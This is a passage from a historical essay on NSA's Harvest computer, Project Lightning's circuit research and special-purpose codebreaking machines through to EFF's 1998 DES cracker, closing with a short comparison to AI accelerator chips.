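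The memory could also do some of the codebreakers' counting. To count how often each letter appears, an ordinary computer reads a letter's current total, adds one and writes the new total back. In Harvest, the letter served as the address, and the fast memory added one to the total stored there. Another feature recorded only whether something had appeared, which took one bit instead of a whole number and so allowed much larger tables.

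The streaming unit could process text much faster than ordinary tape drives could supply it, so IBM developed Tractor, an automated tape library. Its three machines each served two tape drives and could find a cartridge, mount it and thread the tape on a program's command. The library held up to 480 cartridges, which stored about 44 billion characters in all, nearly 250 times the planned capacity of Nomad's tape system. Each drive read 1,128,000 characters a second, so reading the full library through one drive would have taken almost 11 hours.

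The agency hoped that Tractor would find and deliver old messages for depth searches without human help. Burke writes that it could replace about 39,000 ordinary tapes, perhaps enough for all the Soviet messages. But material still reached Harvest by a slower route, in which staff prepared it on ordinary IBM tapes using a smaller computer, then loaded those tapes through Harvest onto Tractor's cartridges. Results also left on ordinary tapes, which the smaller computer printed.

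### Seven million messages in four hours

In one frequently cited job, Harvest scanned more than seven million decrypted messages for any of 7,000 keywords in under four hours. That is at least 1.75 million messages an hour, or about 490 a second. If the messages again averaged 200 letters, Harvest searched about 97,000 letters a second.

Comparing every keyword with every position in the text would have been far too slow:

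- letters to search: 7,000,000 × 200 = 1.4 billion
- comparisons with 7,000 keywords: 1.4 billion × 7,000 = 9.8 trillion
- time at 0.3 microseconds each: about 34 days

The program must therefore have tested many keywords at once, and table lookup is the obvious method. Suppose that each letter takes five bits, as in teleprinter code, and that every keyword has at least four letters. Any four letters then make a 20-bit number. A table with one bit for each possible number fills 16,384 words, exactly one of the six banks of Harvest's main memory. The programmer sets a bit to 1 if some keyword begins with the four letters it represents. At each position in a message, one lookup shows whether any keyword could start there, and the machine examines the text more closely only if one could.

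Searching 1.4 billion positions in four hours gave Harvest about 10 microseconds for each, enough for four references to its main memory, so the reported time is plausible. Reading the text from Tractor would have taken only about 20 minutes, so the tapes did not limit the job. If the messages were longer, Harvest would have had less time for each position.

The example shows that Harvest could search a very large archive in an afternoon. People usually cite it without giving a time for the same job on another computer, and any machine with enough memory could use a table of this kind, so a comparison with commercial machines requires other evidence.

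### How large was the advantage?

The best-known estimate, from Snyder's 1977 article, is that Harvest would be faster than current equipment, in most cases by a factor of 100 to 200. Other accounts give a range of 50 to 200. All these figures seem to go back to the agency's evaluation in the summer of 1957, when Harvest existed only on paper. Fourteen programmers and three engineers roughly estimated how long IBM's design would need for 15 typical problems. For most of the problems, they also estimated the time on another computer or a special-purpose machine.

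Snyder had described the results differently in 1964. He gave 200 as the highest factor and wrote that jobs consisting mainly of sorting would run 50 to 100 times as fast as on the IBM 705, a business computer the agency had started using in 1956. Burke, however, gives a factor of 100 to 200 over the 705 for large data-processing jobs such as sorting.

The 1964 account is probably closest to the evaluation. Snyder gave the date of the report, 31 July 1957, and separated sorting from other tasks, while Burke's note for the passage cites a 1981 interview. IBM had promised the same 100 to 200 for Stretch in 1955, before the agency had evaluated anything, so Snyder or his colleagues may have confused the promise with the estimate. The range of 50 to 200 could combine the lowest sorting figure with the highest figure overall.

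None of these numbers was measured on the finished computer. They also combine comparisons with different kinds of machines, since some of the 15 problems had been running on the agency's own special-purpose machines. Only the sorting comparison with the 705 clearly involves a commercial computer.

By the time Harvest arrived in early 1962, the 705 was out of date. IBM was selling the 7090, a transistorized computer with a memory cycle time of 2.18 microseconds, compared with 12 microseconds for the 704, the scientific computer it had sold alongside the 705. Snyder estimated that the 7090 was about 5.5 times as fast as the 704, in line with the difference in memory speed. Harvest itself was slower than designed. Its streaming unit took 50% longer to process each character, and ordinary arithmetic was slower too.

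If the 7090 was also 5.5 times as fast as the 705 at sorting, Harvest's estimated advantage of 50 to 100 times over the 705 would shrink to roughly 9 to 18 times over the 7090. If Harvest's sorting also slowed as much as its streaming unit did, the advantage would be roughly 6 to 12 times. But sorting large files depends heavily on tape, and Tractor had reached its target of about 100 times the speed of the drives used with the 705, so Harvest's advantage on the largest files may have been greater.

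Harvest's lead was probably also greater for the sliding comparisons its streaming unit was designed for. A simple program on the 7090 would need about five instructions for each pair of letters: load one letter, compare it with the other, record a match, move on and repeat. Fetching each instruction took at least one memory cycle, so each pair would take at least 11 microseconds, about 36 times as long as on Harvest. A skilled programmer could reduce this by packing several letters into one word and comparing them together.

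Harvest had a large lead in speed on some tasks, but it is less certain that it was the best single machine. Snyder wrote in 1964 that it was probably the most logically sophisticated computer in existence, but only "one of the fastest". Much of its general computing power came from Stretch, which IBM had designed for Los Alamos and also sold commercially as the 7030. Only the streaming unit and Tractor were unavailable to other buyers.

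According to Burke, Harvest's design seemed likely in 1957 to put the agency five or ten years ahead of the commercial market. But the machine didn't arrive for nearly five years. IBM improved its commercial computers in the meantime, so the expected lead was partly gone before the agency could use it.

### Did it work well?

Snyder wrote in 1977 that Harvest ran for 14 years on jobs "not conceivable for any other computer" and functioned very well throughout. Kent Sieg was much less favorable in an internal NSA history. He wrote that Harvest cost more than projected, was very difficult to use, ran more slowly than planned and never achieved multiprogramming, the ability to work on several programs at once. He also noted that it stayed in service until 1976.

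Most of the defects Sieg lists also appear in other accounts. Snyder recorded the higher cost and slower circuits in his 1964 history, and added that Harvest arrived 15 months late. He dated the delivery to January 1962 in that history but to February in his later article, and Burke also gives February. Burke confirms that multiprogramming failed. He also reports that the Stretch part could not run while the streaming unit was working, and that only specialists could program the streaming unit.

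To make the machine easier to use, the agency and IBM wrote an operating system that ran jobs in batches and a language, Alpha, in which programmers could describe operations using English words. According to Snyder, these let large numbers of programmers with little training prepare jobs for Harvest, with some loss of efficiency. But at the end of 1963, almost two years after delivery, the agency was not yet using the machine to its full potential. It was also running three 7090s around the clock, mostly on mathematical and scientific work. Harvest had not become the central data factory that some supporters had hoped would replace the agency's card machines and many of its special-purpose devices.

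Sieg and Burke contradict each other about Snyder's role. Sieg wrote that Snyder and Engstrom both opposed Harvest because the technology was not ready and the project would take money from other research. In Burke's account, Engstrom did oppose it, but Snyder fought for it from the beginning. He argued for IBM's offer in 1955 and later headed the agency's Harvest group. In 1960 two senior codebreakers, Joseph Wenger and William Friedman, reviewed the project and found it far short of expectations. Snyder met them to defend it, arguing that it would reach its true speed once programmers had time to develop better software.

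The evidence favors Burke, who cites Snyder's diaries and his unpublished history of Harvest. Sieg's short account contains other mistakes. It dates IBM's proposal to the start of Project Lightning, which began more than a year after the first offer, and calls James Pendergrass a civilian although he was a naval officer. Sieg may have been thinking of the doubts about IBM's memory that Snyder attributed to the agency's engineers in 1955.

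Snyder was therefore judging a project that he had promoted and managed. He retired in 1964, so he saw only about two of the 14 years of service he later praised. Even so, his verdict and Sieg's can both be largely true. Harvest was slower and harder to program than IBM had promised, but it could do some jobs that were impractical on other computers.

Harvest's long service is weaker evidence of a lasting lead. The agency kept Harvest's data files and programs on Tractor cartridges, and IBM had no plans for a commercial version of Tractor when the agency paid for its development. Replacing the computer would have meant copying the whole library to another system and rewriting the programs, so the agency had a reason to keep Harvest running even after faster machines became available.

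## Could money alone buy a thousandfold lead?

In June 1957, a month after IBM delivered its design for Harvest, NSA's contractors began trying to make circuits a thousand times as fast as those in existing computers. Project Lightning had a budget of $25 million over five years, about what Harvest eventually cost with its software. Ordinary production computers ran at about one megacycle, or a million pulses a second, and Lightning's goal was 1,000 megacycles, or one gigahertz. A machine making one comparison per pulse at that speed could do the 875 billion comparisons in the earlier example in 15 minutes, compared with about three days on Harvest.

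Snyder repeats a story that the project began at a cocktail party in July 1956. Ralph Canine, the agency's director, was exasperated that no computer ever caught up with the analysts' demands. "Build me a thousand megacycle machine! I'll get the money!" he said, and Lightning was under way within days. Burke traces the idea further back. John von Neumann, who sat on the agency's Scientific Advisory Board, had been pressing it to pay for circuits a thousand times faster, and Jack Holtwick's team had proposed long-term research on very fast components in a plan finished by June 1956. If Canine did make his promise at the party, it probably mattered mainly because it helped fund an existing idea.

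### A Los Alamos for codebreakers

Lightning was the hardware part of a larger plan called Freehand, which grew out of Holtwick's report and the Hoover Commission's call for an all-out attack on Soviet ciphers. Holtwick wanted $17 million for new computers and 900 more people inside the agency. He asked for even more money for electronics research and a codebreaking "Los Alamos", where leading scientists outside the agency would work on the Soviet problem as physicists had worked on the atomic bomb. Howard Engstrom, who took over the agency's research office in late 1956, thought such a center could succeed with $5 million a year for five years.

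The Defense Department liked the outside projects but held back Holtwick's extra staff and computers until the agency could show progress. The deputy secretary of defense approved Lightning in October 1956. It was endorsed at a White House conference in December, and President Eisenhower personally backed it.

General Electric offered to run the codebreaking center with 200 people, including thirty of the country's most eminent scholars. But the agency's own cryptanalysts did not want to send their most important work outside, and the company never got a contract. A presidential panel under William Baker of Bell Laboratories then proposed moving all advanced cryptanalysis out of the agency. It also urged the agency to drop Lightning and leave general computer research to industry.

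The agency kept Lightning, which was probably easier to accept because it did not require outsiders to see any ciphers. Before the end of 1958 the agency also set up a small research center at Princeton, as Baker had wanted, but according to Burke it let only six of its mathematicians go there and withheld material on real targets for several years.

### A vague target

Howard Campaigne, who had once led the Navy codebreakers' technical work, ran the program. In *Lightning*, an article for agency colleagues, he expected that construction of a computer could start when the research ended. Wigington, in *The LIGHTNING Program*, an insider's review from the project's last months, called the phrase "the Lightning machine" a fallacy. He wrote that the agency wanted fast techniques for use in many machines and could not have afforded a program whose end result was one all-powerful computer. His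 interpretation was also the more convenient one, because no such computer was in sight by then.

Snyder defined the goal differently again, as a system that would run codebreaking tests a thousand times as fast through faster circuits, better logic and other improvements combined. By this definition, the circuits themselves didn't have to be a thousand times faster. But the original plans for research on computer design had been put aside to keep the project manageable, and nearly all the money went to circuits.

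Campaigne admitted that for most of the agency's work, a thousand copies of an existing machine would do nearly as well as one machine a thousand times as fast. Total capacity therefore mattered more to the agency than the speed of its best single machine. He wanted both, and argued that faster circuits were the cheapest way to add capacity, because a thousandfold increase in speed would cost much less than a thousand machines.

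Engstrom could not find anyone to manage the whole project. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory would not take it on, and he thought the agency had too few people even to supervise contractors. He therefore divided the work among IBM, RCA and Sperry Rand, the successor to Remington Rand, with smaller contracts for Philco and several universities. For the first 18 months, the agency gave the contractors almost no technical direction. It had planned to choose a single contractor about halfway through, but by then none had done enough for it to decide.

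### Faster switches

The speed of light limited every design. Light can travel almost 1,000 feet between pulses at one megacycle, but only 11.8 inches at 1,000 megacycles, and signals in wires are slower. If one part of a computer needs a result from another before it can continue, the two must be very close together or the computer has to wait.

The researchers also had no instruments that could follow such short pulses. They invented sampling oscilloscopes, which built up a picture of a repeating signal from many single readings but could not capture a signal that occurred only once.

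A cryotron is a switch that works because some metals lose all electrical resistance near absolute zero and regain it in a magnetic field. *The Cryotron*, an MIT memorandum by Buck, describes one he made from a straight wire about an inch long with a second wire wound around it. Current in the outer wire created a magnetic field that restored the inner wire's resistance. The winding's inductance resisted quick changes in current, which made the switch too slow for Lightning, so researchers replaced the wires with very thin layers of metal on glass. Campaigne hoped that these films would be cheap to mass-produce as well as fast.

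The circuits had to sit in liquid helium, inside a flask surrounded by liquid nitrogen. Nobody could reach through the flask's two-inch neck to repair a fault, and a circuit stopped working when removed. The films were also slower than the researchers had hoped. Wigington blamed this partly on a mismatch in impedance, or opposition to changing current, between the switches and their connecting wires. Such a mismatch reflects part of a signal back along the wire, and the circuit may have to wait for the echoes to fade. The agency stopped supporting IBM's work on low-temperature circuits in 1961, though the company continued with a smaller team.

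Sieg's NSA history lists the development of the cryotron "to lower computer operating temperatures" among the advances that came from these projects. This gets the purpose backwards, because cryotrons had to be kept cold, which made them hard to use. The agency also had a cryotron research project before Lightning began.

**Thin magnetic films.** Sperry Rand replaced the ring-shaped cores of existing memories with flat magnetic films, which switched faster because they had less reluctance, or opposition to magnetic flux. They worked at room temperature, and a manufacturer could plate hundreds of them onto a microscope slide, whereas cores had to go onto wires one by one. Even Campaigne conceded that films would fall somewhat short of 1,000 megacycles, and suggested running more of them in parallel to make up the difference. Films were the only one of Lightning's main techniques to reach a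 commercial computer soon afterwards, as the fast memory of Sperry Rand's UNIVAC 1107, first delivered in 1962.

Leo Esaki announced the tunnel diode in January 1958, seven months after Lightning began, and it became RCA's main research subject. Electrons cross the diode's extremely thin junction almost instantly, through a quantum effect called tunnelling. Over part of the diode's voltage range, raising the voltage reduces the current, so a circuit can settle in either of two states, one for 0 and one for 1.

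The diode was fast, but the wire leading to it could slow it down. Wigington gives the example of a wire with an inductance of one nanohenry, a tiny amount. At 1,000 megacycles, its impedance is:

2π × 1,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 6.28 ohms

The wire's resistance is negligible compared with a transistor's output resistance of 1,000 ohms. But it is more than twelve times the half ohm inside a tunnel junction, so the wire determines how fast a tunnel-junction circuit can run.

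**Resonant circuits.** Lightning's contractors also tried storing a bit in the timing of a microwave signal. A circuit driven at twice its natural frequency starts to oscillate in one of two opposite phases and stays in that phase. One phase can represent 0 and the other 1. Engineers in Japan had already built a working computer on this principle at lower frequencies, so the contractors needed to find out whether it would also work at much higher ones.

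### Leaving transistors to others

During the exploratory phase, which ended in December 1958, all the contractors reported that transistors were important for fast computing. There were reports that a circuit the size of a pinhead could hold 1,000 components. In 1959 the agency nevertheless dropped its research on fast transistors and on integrated circuits, which put many components on one chip. Other programs, mainly the Nike-Zeus antimissile project, were already paying for work on transistors, and Campaigne thought the agency had three other ways to reach its goal.

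According to Snyder, most commercial computers after Lightning relied mainly on transistors and integrated circuits because manufacturers could mass-produce them more easily. Transistors were also less sensitive to small wiring imperfections, as the nanohenry example shows, and unlike cryotrons they did not need liquid helium.

Former Sperry Rand engineers founded Control Data Corporation in 1957. On a small budget, the company developed circuits that ran at 2.5 megacycles and soon at 10. Ten megacycles was only a hundredth of Lightning's goal, but the circuits were rugged enough for the agency's engineers to use as a model for their own. Burke writes that standard circuits took a generation to reach even 100 megacycles.

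### How close did Lightning come?

Wigington measured the program's progress against the operating times of two computers from about 1957, the IBM 704 and the Univac 1103A, divided by a thousand. Dividing by a thousand turns microseconds (millionths of a second) into nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

| Operation | Computers of about 1957 | Thousandfold goal | Lightning's results |
|---|---|---|---|
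| Electrical signal rises | 0.2–0.3 microseconds | 0.2–0.3 nanoseconds | 0.2–0.3 nanoseconds |
| Data shifts by one bit | 1 microsecond | 1 nanosecond | 2–5 nanoseconds |
| Memory completes a cycle | 10–20 microseconds | 10–20 nanoseconds | 25 nanoseconds in a very simple memory; 170–200 in a sizable one |

He concluded that Lightning was within a factor of two to five of its goals. That is fair for the circuits and the simple memory, but the sizable memory was roughly 9 to 20 times slower than the goal. He expected it to reach 100 nanoseconds or less within six months, which could still have left it as much as ten times too slow. It was already 50 to 120 times as fast as the memories of 1957. But a computer cannot run much faster than its memory supplies instructions and data, so one built from these parts would probably have given a speedup closer to a hundredfold than a thousandfold.

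Lightning produced more than 160 published articles, 320 patent applications and 71 university theses. It may also have helped Harvest, whose fast memory needed diodes that recovered more quickly between pulses. Sperry Rand's plant in Norwalk supplied them, and in 1977 Snyder wrote that the plant had developed them under Lightning's sponsorship. Wigington, writing about 15 years earlier, thought this highly probable but noted that nobody had fully traced the diode's development back to the research.

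### Did the agency waste its money?

Lightning may have been a reasonable bet, even though the agency backed cryotrons, films and resonant circuits and the industry chose transistors and chips. So many others were already funding transistors that a few million dollars more would probably have made little difference, and the agency could buy the results whoever paid for the research.

Relying on others limited what the agency could gain. If transistors turned out best, every other customer could buy them too. The agency could get ahead in circuit speed only if one of the less popular techniques worked.

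Snyder believed that Lightning was the largest computer research effort the US government had supported. The government still spent far more on machines. The early-warning radar computers that IBM was building had a budget of nearly $1 billion, forty times Lightning's. More money might have allowed work on additional techniques to continue, but Wigington does not blame the shortfall on the budget. He says support from the top was continuous and nobody made arbitrary cuts.

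He thought the agency had assigned too few of its own engineers. Only a handful ever worked directly on Lightning, some part-time, and he believed a larger team in the second phase would have recognized sooner which subjects to drop. The agency was also slow to ask how it would use the circuits. RCA and Sperry Rand did not begin trial designs for the agency's kinds of problems until September 1961. When an agency engineer asked the staff in charge of special-purpose machines what they wanted, they put high reliability first, but also wanted speed and reasonable cost.

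Some of what the researchers learned was useful whichever type of switch succeeded. At these speeds, they had to treat every wire as a transmission line, as radar engineers already did, and match its impedance to the parts at each end. Sperry Rand developed one of the earliest methods for making strip lines, which are flat conductors suited to this purpose. Designers of fast transistor computers had to solve the same problems.

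### A lead the agency could not keep

Campaigne described Lightning as a way to preserve the agency's advantage in speed. He argued that codebreakers had sometimes succeeded through computing efforts that others thought impossible, and should keep doing so while they could. But the agency let its contractors publish and sent their progress reports to other government laboratories, and one of the program's objectives was to stimulate the industry.

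The agency had practical reasons for this openness. Wigington writes that Lightning would have been less successful without other laboratories' published research. The agency also repeatedly told its contractors that it could not afford to be a technology's only customer. It needed commercial buyers to bring down the price, and those buyers would then have the same components.

This would have prevented a lasting lead in components even if the cryotrons had worked. It is harder to show that Lightning sped up the whole industry. Snyder says it undoubtedly made companies accelerate their own research, but he doesn't compare this with what they would have done otherwise. Wigington says Lightning produced most of the recent publications on ultra-high-speed digital electronics, which suggests it influenced other researchers. It probably influenced products less, since most manufacturers chose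 transistors. According to the Computer History Museum, some of the knowledge spread when a researcher named Slade left NSA to work on cryotrons at the consulting firm A.D. Little, whose program received regular funding and visits from NSA, IBM and RCA, among others.

The agency could still build secret machines from components that anyone could buy. In 1968 IBM delivered Aztek, a special-purpose machine that Burke calls the attempt to put Lightning's research to use. It did its task 2,400 times as fast as the IBM 7030, the commercial version of Stretch. The 7030 was a 1950s design, so the comparison overstates Aztek's advantage over computers of its own time. Lightning's circuits also don't explain all of the speedup, because Burke reports advantages of about a thousandfold for other special-purpose machines from a program that had started with slower, existing technology.

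## What could special-purpose codebreaking machines do that ordinary computers could not?

Years before Lightning, the agency owned machines that used ordinary components and were still faster than its computers. One was Hecate, which ERA built for the Navy's codebreakers to attack messages from a Hagelin cipher machine. It tried one wheel setting after another until it found one that fitted. *Cryptanalytic Machines in NSA* (Wheatley, 1953), an internal catalogue, gives its speed as 75,000 trials a second. Atlas, the Navy codebreakers' first computer, dates from about the same time. It needed at least 32 microseconds to fetch one instruction from its drum, and Hecate could finish two trials in that time.

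The C-38, a common Hagelin model, had six wheels with 26, 25, 23, 21, 19 and 17 positions, which gives 101,405,850 combinations. At its listed speed, Hecate could have tried them all in under 23 minutes. If a program needed 50 instructions per trial, Atlas would have taken at least 45 hours, or 120 times as long. In practice, a smaller device handled two of the wheels, so Hecate had fewer settings to try.

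### Where the time goes

A programmed computer spends much of its time fetching instructions. A special-purpose machine avoids this because its wiring takes the place of the program. Burke writes that by the late 1940s, codebreakers who favored such machines were arguing that a computer needed hundreds or even thousands of clock ticks for the simplest codebreaking operation. They thought fixed circuits could be hundreds of times faster.

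Fixed circuits can also work at the same time. While one compares two letters, another can read the next pair and a third can add up the score. A computer with a single processor has to do these steps one after another. Special-purpose circuits can also use fewer parts, because a circuit for teleprinter text needs to handle only five bits at a time, whereas Atlas moved 24 bits even when working on a single letter.

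This speed was useful only if the text reached the circuits quickly enough. During the war, the codebreakers' desk-sized I.C. Machine could compare two texts of up to 600 letters at every offset in a few seconds. But somebody had to photograph the texts onto glass plates first, so the machines were grouped next to a darkroom. Preparing the data remained a large job after the war. A speaker at NSA told colleagues about a machine division of 800 people, 200 of whom punched cards and tapes.

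Computers were the better choice for some jobs. In his introduction to the 1953 catalogue, Howard Campaigne gives the example of a step in an attack on a problem called Bootstraps. Doing it once by hand took several hundred hours and cost nearly $1,000. Punched-card equipment cut the cost to about $32.50, and a program for Atlas cut it to $1.25. The agency paid more than $500,000 for the second Skate, one of its special-purpose machines, which was enough to pay for 400,000 runs of the Bootstraps program.

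### Demon and Goldberg

Demon attacked pairs of messages that analysts already knew to be in depth. It needed a list of cribs, words or phrases that a message probably contains. The Demons worked on teleprinter traffic, but this example of the method uses ordinary letters, numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25. The cipher adds the key to the text, starting again at 0 after 25. The two cipher texts are YSG and FYF.

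1. The machine assumes that the first message says THE. Subtracting THE from YSG gives the key 5, 11, 2.
2. It subtracts this key from the second message, FYF, and gets AND.
3. It looks up AND in a stored list of common groups and finds it, so the guess is probably right.

If the machine had tried FOR instead of THE, the second message would have come out as MUQ, which is not on the list.

The Demons kept their stored groups on a magnetic drum. *Brief Description of Analytic Machine* (Wheatley, 1954), a later installment of the catalogue, says that the drum turned 3,500 times a minute and that the machine tested every crib at one position each second. A 200-letter message would therefore have taken a little over three minutes. ERA delivered five Demons between October 1948 and June 1954. The last model took up more than 1,000 square feet.

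Histories differ over which machine had the first drum. Snyder believed that Demon's was the first in practical use in the United States. The VIP Club, an association of retired employees of ERA's successor companies, reproduces a company history that credits Goldberg, another ERA machine, and dates it to 1947. Both claims can be true, because ERA began Goldberg first and designed it around a drum, but then took drums from the unfinished machine to build Demon, which entered service a year before Goldberg.

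The Navy originally wanted Goldberg to switch between all the main codebreaking tests. Urgent work narrowed the plan to an advanced comparator for attacking new teleprinter ciphers, although operators could still change its task with plugboards.

Goldberg contained more than 7,000 tubes and cost more than $250,000. One drum supplied data for the calculation while another filled from tape. Goldberg also had a threshold circuit, so it printed only the promising results. Bush's earlier machine had wasted a great deal of time by printing every result. ERA delivered Goldberg in late 1949, more than a year late, and kept working on it until 1951. The Navy cancelled the order for a second one.

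According to Burke, Goldberg made 20,000 comparisons a second, 250 times as many as the 70mm version of Bush's Comparator. That would put the older machine at 80 a second, about a quarter of the speed Bush had originally aimed for. But elsewhere Burke says comparators of the mid-1940s made hundreds of comparisons a second, which would make Goldberg well under 200 times as fast.

A "comparison" could also involve different amounts of work on different machines. Icky, a film machine of 1943, made 3,600 comparisons a second by Wheatley's count, but each one covered a strip of text 35 characters wide. Such figures can show how fast a machine was at its own job, but they are much less reliable for ranking machines.

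### Comparators for Soviet traffic

The Army's codebreakers also needed a comparator for teleprinter messages, and in 1948 their engineers built a rough one. It became Connie, which read two paper tapes with photocells and made 5,000 comparisons a second. The engineers adapted it for general work in 1949, and an improved model in 1954 could give some matches more weight than others.

The agency developed Robin from Connie. The name comes from "round robin", as the machine compared every message in a set with every other, a search that involves billions of alignments for 10,000 messages. Burke writes that the agency built a large set of Robins for a single Soviet problem and that they achieved little. A comparator, however fast, can find reused key only if the sender has reused some.

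The agency chose comparators partly because it knew so little about some Soviet machines. A Bombe imitated the cipher machine it was used against, so its designers had to understand how that machine worked. A comparator needs only the cipher text, so it can be used earlier in an attack. In the late 1940s, the codebreakers did not know enough about the Soviet machine they called Albatross to build anything like a Bombe for it, and in 1950 they asked for a comparator project instead.

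### Sled

In 1945 the Army and Navy both imagined a machine that would have the speed of fixed circuits without being tied to one cipher. It would contain a separate box of circuits for each common codebreaking task, such as counting, sliding or looking up groups. Operators would connect the boxes through a central switch in whatever order a problem required. If an enemy changed a cipher, the operators would only have to rearrange the connections.

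The Army's version, Sled, took eight years. The codebreakers wanted IBM to build it, but the company did not agree until the summer of 1948. An emergency then forced IBM to produce a stripped-down version, Skate, which handled only numbers. By the time Skate was fully working, its original target had disappeared, though the agency found other uses for it.

IBM delivered two Sleds in the first half of 1953. Burke gives their top speed as 30 million comparisons a second, 1,500 times Goldberg's. They had 32 counters, delay lines for sliding messages past each other, and a drum that held 48,000 characters. Operators set them up with plugboards and electronic switches, and Burke says the "programs" looked more like engineers' timing diagrams than lists of instructions, so the agency still needed skilled people to prepare each job.

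In one job, analysts had recovered 3,000 stretches of key, each ten groups long, and used Sled to check whether the enemy had reused any of them. Sled tested all 3,000 against ten groups of a new message in 14 seconds. That took 30,000 subtractions, or about 2,100 a second, each followed by a check for known code groups. Sled could make 30 million comparisons a second, or about 14,000 for every subtraction, so either each check took thousands of comparisons or most of the 14 seconds went to something else.

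On paper, Sled was faster at one narrow task than Harvest, which IBM delivered nine years later. At its top speed, Sled would have taken about eight hours to make the 875 billion comparisons in the earlier example of 10,000 messages, compared with three days for Harvest. But Sled's drum could hold only about 240 messages of 200 letters each, and the rest would have had to be fed in on punched cards. Harvest's main memory held 16 times as much, and its tape library held billions of characters, so it could apply a similar test to a whole archive.

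### When the target changed

Hiawatha, the electronic Bombe that the Navy cancelled in 1948, was not the only machine to lose its target. The wartime entries in Wheatley's catalogues include several others:

| Machine | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Asp | Deciphering Japanese call signs | Worked for two or three months in 1944 before the system changed; the Navy stopped work on a second |
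| Mamba | Finding where enciphered code messages fitted a known key | Two arrived in December 1944, after the problem had died |
| Amber | Finding depth in Japanese weather messages | Arrived too late in 1945, but was still doing general comparison work in 1953 |

Amber lasted because it was a comparator and could be used on more than one cipher. Mamba depended on a peculiarity of one code, in which every correct group was divisible by three, and the Navy had taken both Mambas apart by 1953. A narrower circuit may be faster or simpler, but an enemy has more ways to make it useless.

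The agency tried to reduce this risk with a project called Dervish. Its engineers developed standard electronic units that they could use in one machine and then reuse in another. A demonstration model combined units for imitating cipher wheels, adding, counting and storing. A change of cipher could still have made a machine obsolete, but the agency would have saved some of the parts and design work.

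### Searching every key

Most figures for the agency's machines come from its own staff, and outsiders cannot repeat the tests. A machine built in public in 1998 gives a clearer measure of what special circuits can gain. It attacked the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that the US government had adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. A DES key has 56 bits, so the number of possible keys is:

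2⁵⁶ = 72,057,594,037,927,936, or about 72 quadrillion

The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued from the start that the Data Encryption Standard's 56-bit key was too short. In *Exhaustive Cryptanalysis of the NBS Data Encryption Standard* (1977), they described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second. It could try every key in about 20 hours, and they estimated it would cost $20 million. Government officials disputed the estimate, and no one is publicly known to have built the machine.

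The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wanted to settle the argument. For less than $250,000, it built a machine with more than 1,800 custom chips, and it published the design in the book *Cracking DES* (1998). Each chip had 24 identical search units. A unit took 16 clock ticks to test a key, one for each of the cipher's 16 rounds of scrambling, and the clock ran at 40 million ticks a second:

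- keys per unit: 40,000,000 ÷ 16 = 2.5 million a second
- keys per chip: 2.5 million × 24 = 60 million a second

The whole machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, somewhat less than the theoretical total for its chips. At that rate it would need a little over nine days to try every key, and would find the right one in half that time on average. In July 1998 it solved a public challenge in 56 hours, after searching about a quarter of the keys.

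A desktop computer with a 200-megahertz Pentium processor could test about a million keys a second. Its clock ran five times as fast as the one in EFF's chip, but it needed about 200 ticks for each key where a search unit needed 16. This made each unit 12.5 times as efficient per tick. With 24 units on a chip and a clock a fifth as fast, the chip's advantage was:

12.5 × 24 ÷ 5 = 60 times

Part of this gain came from the design of DES, which repeatedly rearranges individual bits. A special-purpose chip can do this through crossed wires in almost no time, while an ordinary processor needs a series of instructions.

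| Machine | Cost | Keys per second | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop computer, late 1990s | About $1,500 | 1 million | 2,283 years |
| EFF machine, 1998 | Under $250,000 | 90 billion | 9.3 days |
| Diffie and Hellman's design, 1977 | $20 million (estimated) | 1 trillion | 20 hours |

Matching EFF's machine would have taken 90,000 desktop computers. At $1,500 each, they would have cost $135 million, about 540 times what EFF spent. Faster desktops might have halved that ratio, so the gain per dollar was probably several hundredfold. The codebreakers claimed gains in the same range for fixed circuits in the late 1940s.

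In early 1998, volunteers coordinated by the group distributed.net solved an earlier DES challenge in 39 days, using spare time on tens of thousands of ordinary computers. This required recruiting the public, which an agency trying to keep its target secret could not do.

EFF's machine tested about 360,000 keys a second per dollar, compared with 50,000 in Diffie and Hellman's design. That is a sevenfold improvement in 21 years, or about twentyfold after inflation, but chips had improved far more. Diffie and Hellman may have been too optimistic for 1977, because they assumed a price of about $10 for a chip that did not yet exist. EFF also had to spread its design costs over fewer than 2,000 chips, while Diffie and Hellman had planned for a million. Even if the machine had cost several times their estimate in 1977, a government could have afforded it.

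### Hardware that can change its circuits

EFF's chips could only search for DES keys. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA), by contrast, is a chip whose user can change the connections between its many small logic circuits by loading a new file. The user gets a circuit made for one task, as in Sled, but can replace it quickly without moving any plugs.

In the late 1980s, the Supercomputing Research Center in Maryland, which did research for NSA, used 32 of these chips to build Splash, a machine that fitted into two slots of an ordinary Sun workstation. *Building and Using a Highly Parallel Programmable Logic Array* (Gokhale et al., 1991) reported that Splash compared DNA sequences about 300 times as fast as a Cray-2, one of the leading supercomputers of the 1980s. This task is similar to the comparators' work, since both involve lining up two long strings from a small alphabet and scoring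 the matches.

The center later built a larger version, Splash 2. Supercomputers were still needed for long calculations with precise numbers, which the Cray was designed for and Splash would have done badly. Splash and Splash 2 were also difficult to program, because users had to design a circuit instead of writing a program. Both limits also applied to Sled.

### What a count of supercomputers would miss

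Someone counting supercomputers in the 1990s would have overlooked both Splash and EFF's machine. Splash looked like a workstation with two extra boards. EFF's machine filled a few cabinets, and an ordinary personal computer controlled it. The TOP500, the standard list of supercomputers, ranks machines by how fast they solve large sets of equations. EFF's machine could not have run that test, although it could find DES keys more cheaply than any supercomputer.

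The same problem affects any estimate of how far ahead the agency was. Someone who knew about every Cray it bought would know much about its general computing but very little about its speed on particular ciphers. A better estimate would also have to take into account its orders for custom chips, the electricity its buildings used and the number of engineers it employed.

### Is the same gain possible in AI?

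Special circuits brought such large gains in codebreaking because companies had designed ordinary processors for other work. AI is different because training a model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and chip companies already compete to build the fastest hardware for this.

AI accelerators, chips designed for the arithmetic of AI models, contain circuits built for matrix multiplication. According to Nvidia, the ordinary arithmetic units of its H100 chip, introduced in 2022, perform about 67 trillion operations a second, while its matrix units perform almost 1,000 trillion, about 15 times as many. Part of the gain comes from using less precise numbers, which AI models tolerate well. Anyone who buys the chip already benefits from this specialized design.

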